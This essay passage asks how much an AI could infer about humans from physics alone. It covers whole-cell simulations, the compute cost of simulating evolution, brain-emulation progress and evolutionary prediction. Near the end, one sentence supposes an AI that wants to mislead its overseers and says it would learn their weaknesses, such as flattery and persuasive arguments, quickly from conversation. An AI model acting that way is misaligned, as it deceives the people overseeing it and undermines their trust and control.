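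It can skip so much because the team supplied measurements in place of the steps it left out:

- the DNA sequence, which is about a million bits
- the positions of the cell's 503 ribosomes (the machines that build proteins), from electron microscope images of frozen cells
- reaction rates, mostly from decades of experiments on related organisms
- starting concentrations of small molecules, which the team mostly scaled from the bacterium *E. coli*
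- the amount of each protein, which the team also used to set how readily the cell copies each gene

The 2026 model also relied on microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. According to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, it included an artificial force that pushes the two copies of the chromosome apart, because nobody knows what separates them in this organism. The simulated cycle came within about two minutes of the real one on average, which is impressive for a model with thousands of interacting parts. But University of Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* describes the team as repeatedly refining the simulations against experiments, so the match was not a blind prediction.

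A reasoner without a laboratory would have to calculate the reaction rates rather than measure them, and small errors in the energy barriers would make those rates badly wrong. A cell can be sensitive to such errors. Even with measured rates, 33 of the 207 simulated well-stirred cells stalled because two competing reactions used up one type of fuel molecule.

As models improve, they may predict some of what researchers now measure and supply as input. The earlier simulations copied the ribosomes' positions from images. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* starts from the same positions but tests whether physics alone would maintain them, and attributes the arrangement to the cell's many positively charged proteins. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a more detailed model,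 which groups atoms into small clusters. The model represents a cell half the normal width and contains 7,193 proteins, but its composition again comes from measurements.

The DNA sequence is a harder input to replace, because Venter's researchers got it by editing the genome of a bacterium that had already evolved.

### The cost of replaying evolution

A reasoner who tried to produce genomes by simulating the history of life atom by atom would need more than 10⁷² operations. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms, and life has existed for about 10³² femtoseconds. The estimate assumes one operation per carbon atom per femtosecond. The average amount of carbon in living things over that time was somewhat lower, because land plants hold most of it today and appeared late. But the estimate also leaves out hydrogen and oxygen, and each step would take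 many operations per atom. Including the atoms in the oceans raises the total to about 10⁷⁹.

Simulating only nervous systems would take far less computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy, estimated how much computing all animal brains have done since neurons evolved. She assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny worm-like creature whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ operations over about 10¹⁶ seconds.

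Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, started from insects instead. If 10¹⁹ insects each have 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, there are 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they allowed ten times as many for all animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, while a realistic model of its electrical signals takes 1.2 million. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The lower figure looks about a thousand times too small, since their own numbers give 10³⁴.

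In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. A system's energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through in a second, to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram of matter. A quantum computer would also need at least 10¹²⁰ operations to simulate the whole universe.

| Calculation | Operations |
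|---|---|
| Neurons only (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Neurons only (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Carbon atoms in living things | over 10⁷² |
| Atoms in the oceans | about 10⁷⁹ |
| Everything the universe can have computed (Lloyd) | 10¹²⁰ |

Lloyd's bound therefore does not rule out an atom-level run, but the energy required makes one hopeless. Erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If simulating each atom for one step erased a single bit, a computer that captured all the Sun's light would need more than 10¹⁷ years for the carbon atoms alone, and the Sun will last only about another 5 billion. A computer that never erased anything could escape this limit in theory, but nobody has built a useful one. At roughly the efficiency of today's GPUs, 10¹¹ operations per joule, 10⁴¹ operations would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 45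 minutes. No human project could supply that much, but a civilisation able to build on the scale of the solar system conceivably could.

The neuron-only run leaves out a great deal, however. Cotra notes that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computing than simulating the nervous system. Simulating bodies, parasites, plants and weather would take still more. Shulman and Bostrom write that complete physical accuracy would make the requirements "utterly infeasible", but they think nobody would need it. Engineers could breed simulated creatures in an artificial environment that rewards intelligence directly, which might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten.

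Those savings help someone who wants intelligence of any kind. They are much less useful for deriving human beings, because an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably not produce creatures with our appetites, fears and family lives. For example, Shulman and Bostrom count the contest between parasites and immune systems as waste, but some biologists think parasites are the reason so many animals reproduce sexually.

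### Picking out humans

A simulation of evolution gives one possible history. Different random mutations or a slightly different starting planet would give another. Suppose a reasoner simulated a thousand planets and found tool-making animals on twenty of them. It could not work out from the laws of physics which of these animals, if any, resembled the people who built its computer.

A computer using the whole universe could search for our exact history by simulating more planets, but Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations allow fewer than 10⁴⁸ (about 2¹⁶⁰) atom-level simulations. If our history depends on more than about 160 independent coin tosses, that search would be unlikely to find it. The human genome alone probably contains millions of such accidents.

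Data about us would greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A reasoner that knew how the first toss came out could discard every run that got it wrong and continue from one that got it right. It would need about two attempts per toss, so 160 tosses would take about 320 short attempts instead of 10⁴⁸ full runs. But someone would have to tell it the result of each toss, so it would be getting our history from data rather than deriving it.

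The alternative is to search the simulation for a kind of creature, using a criterion such as "uses language" or "builds computers". The reasoner has to supply this criterion. An AI can get one from the fact that it runs on a computer, which narrows the search to planets whose inhabitants build computers.

We don't know how many planets have intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a world where intelligence usually develops once there is life with one where it develops on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both worlds, every civilisation finds that evolution produced it. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about which world we live in, at least on some views of how to reason about one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, however, we should favour theories that imply more observers, which makes it more likely that intelligence evolves easily, almost before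 we look at any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find that objectionable.

Other clever animals are better evidence, because our existence did not depend on them. Slides by Shulman use the octopus, the crow and the elephant as examples. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was something like a flatworm, so considerable intelligence has evolved from very simple nervous systems more than once. He lists three possible explanations: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from an octopus or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one, or the flatworm may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. If either of the last two is right, a reasoner might have to simulate an enormous number of planets before finding one with human-level intelligence.

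### Simulating brains

Simulating a brain takes much less computing than simulating evolution. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. One modern GPU is fast enough for that, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and a GPU has at most 0.288. The same figures per neuron imply something like 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. The largest supercomputers can run that fast, and knowing what to simulate is a harder problem than getting enough computing power.

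Neuroscientists need to know which neurons connect to which, and how each one behaves. They get the wiring by cutting a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographing them and tracing every cell. They get the behaviour of the neurons by recording them in a living animal. By September 2025 they had reached this point:

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
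| Roundworm *C. elegans* | complete, in about ten animals | about half |
| Fruit fly | complete | tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | photographed, tracing under way | about 80% |
| Mouse | a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | about a million, or 1% |
| Human | a cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | a tiny sample |

The roundworm shows that wiring alone is not enough to work out how a nervous system functions. It has about 300 neurons, whose wiring biologists published in 1986. Models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviour, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the step from structure to function as unsolved. Electron microscope images show where connections are but reveal little about which chemicals they use or how strongly they act. The images also miss most of the effects of hormones and other signalling molecules that spread between cells.

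Results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in which every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The wiring, and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, came from brain images. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also indicated which neurons lay in between, and experiments on real flies mostly matched its predictions.

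This is probably the closest anyone has come to predicting behaviour from wiring, but it still relied on some behavioural data. The team adjusted one number, the strength of a connection, to give a sensible response to sugar. They also knew from earlier experiments which neurons detect sugar and which ones move the mouthparts. Feeding is close to a reflex, so it is far easier to predict than a fly's choice between two mates.

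In another 2024 model, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, assumed that its job is to detect motion, and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network detected motion well in videos. They did not train it on recordings of neural activity, yet the activity of the simulated neurons matched what experimenters had measured in many earlier studies. This result should encourage optimists, since evolutionary theory can often suggest what an organ is for.

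However, both models start from the wiring of an actual fly. Nobody has predicted the behaviour of any animal from physics, or calculated an animal's wiring from its genome. The human genome is too small to list every connection in a brain. If there are 10¹⁴ connections, Cotra's lower figure, and naming the target of each takes about 36 bits, the list would fill 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, while chance and experience settle many of the details. To derive a human mind from the genome, a reasoner would have to simulate the brain's growth and then the person's childhood.

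Recovering a mind from its outputs is no easier, because many different brains could produce the same outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

### What theory could predict about people

A reasoner without enough computing power to run a simulation could still reason as evolutionary biologists do. The best example I know of involves the naked mole-rat. In the 1970s the biologist Richard Alexander gave lectures on why no known vertebrate lived as termites do, with one breeding queen and many workers that help raise her young. If such an animal existed, he said, it would be a burrowing mammal of the dry tropics that ate large underground tubers and lived in hard clay soil, safe from nearly everything except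 snakes. A listener told him that this sounded like the naked mole-rat of East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis, who had been studying the species, reported in 1981 that its colonies did have a single breeding female and non-breeding workers.

Alexander used theory to reach a specific and surprising conclusion. But he started from what biologists knew about termites, rodents and tropical soils, and he described a way of life without predicting that the animal would be nearly hairless or dig with its teeth. Someone reasoning from physics would not have his examples or know that burrowing mammals exist.

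An AI could reason in the same way from the fact that somebody built its computer. No single animal could do that in one lifetime, so the builders must cooperate in large numbers, pass on what they learn, and have some open-ended way to communicate. If natural selection shaped them, they probably avoid injury and favour their relatives. They probably also care what others think of them, because creatures that depend on cooperation gain from a good reputation. Thinking uses energy, so they are likely to rely on quick rules that work in familiar situations and fail in strange ones. Even these inferences are uncertain, because octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary, and ants cooperate in millions without caring about reputation.

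Human languages can't be derived from the laws of physics. People speak about 7,000 of them, and a baby from any population can learn any of these, so neither physics nor the human genome determines which one a person speaks. Specifying a vocabulary of 20,000 words, each made of five sounds from a set of 30, takes about 490,000 bits. Theory could supply a few of those bits, for instance by predicting that common words tend to be short. The rest are accidents, which we would have to look up in a dictionary.

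A reasoner might predict some human values, such as that parents love their children and groups punish cheats, but not others, such as whether a society buries or burns its dead. The same goes for human weaknesses. It could work out that people have limited attention and cannot check everything they are told, but not which optical illusions fool them, what flatters them or which arguments they find hard to resist. An AI that wanted to mislead its overseers would learn these things much faster from a few conversations than from any calculation.

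### Observations that would change this estimate

The estimate that theory can predict a rough sketch of social creatures, but almost none of the particulars, may be too low. One sign would be a whole-cell model that calculated reaction rates from the DNA sequence and correctly predicted the division time of a bacterium that nobody had grown. Another would be a simulation that grew a worm's nervous system from its genome and got the wiring and behaviour right. Either result would show that the measurements in today's models save computing but are not essential. If we found intelligent life that had evolved independently and had something like music or grammar, far more of human nature would be predictable than now seems likely.

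The estimate would be too high if evolution is less regular than biologists expect. To test this, researchers could simulate many worlds with the same rules, let creatures with simple brains evolve in each, and count how often the intelligent ones favoured kin or kept track of cheats. The sketch would be fairly safe if those habits appeared in 900 worlds out of 1,000. If they appeared in only 50, a reasoner would know little about its makers except that they could build it.

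Biologists could also deliberately repeat Alexander's feat. They describe thousands of new species each year, and nobody has recorded how most of them behave. An AI could predict a new animal's group size, mating system and parental care from its body size, diet and habitat before anyone observed its behaviour. Copying the behaviour of the nearest known relative would often give the right answer, so the AI would have to do better to show it was reasoning from theory. Even then, it would have learned its theory from books about other animals.
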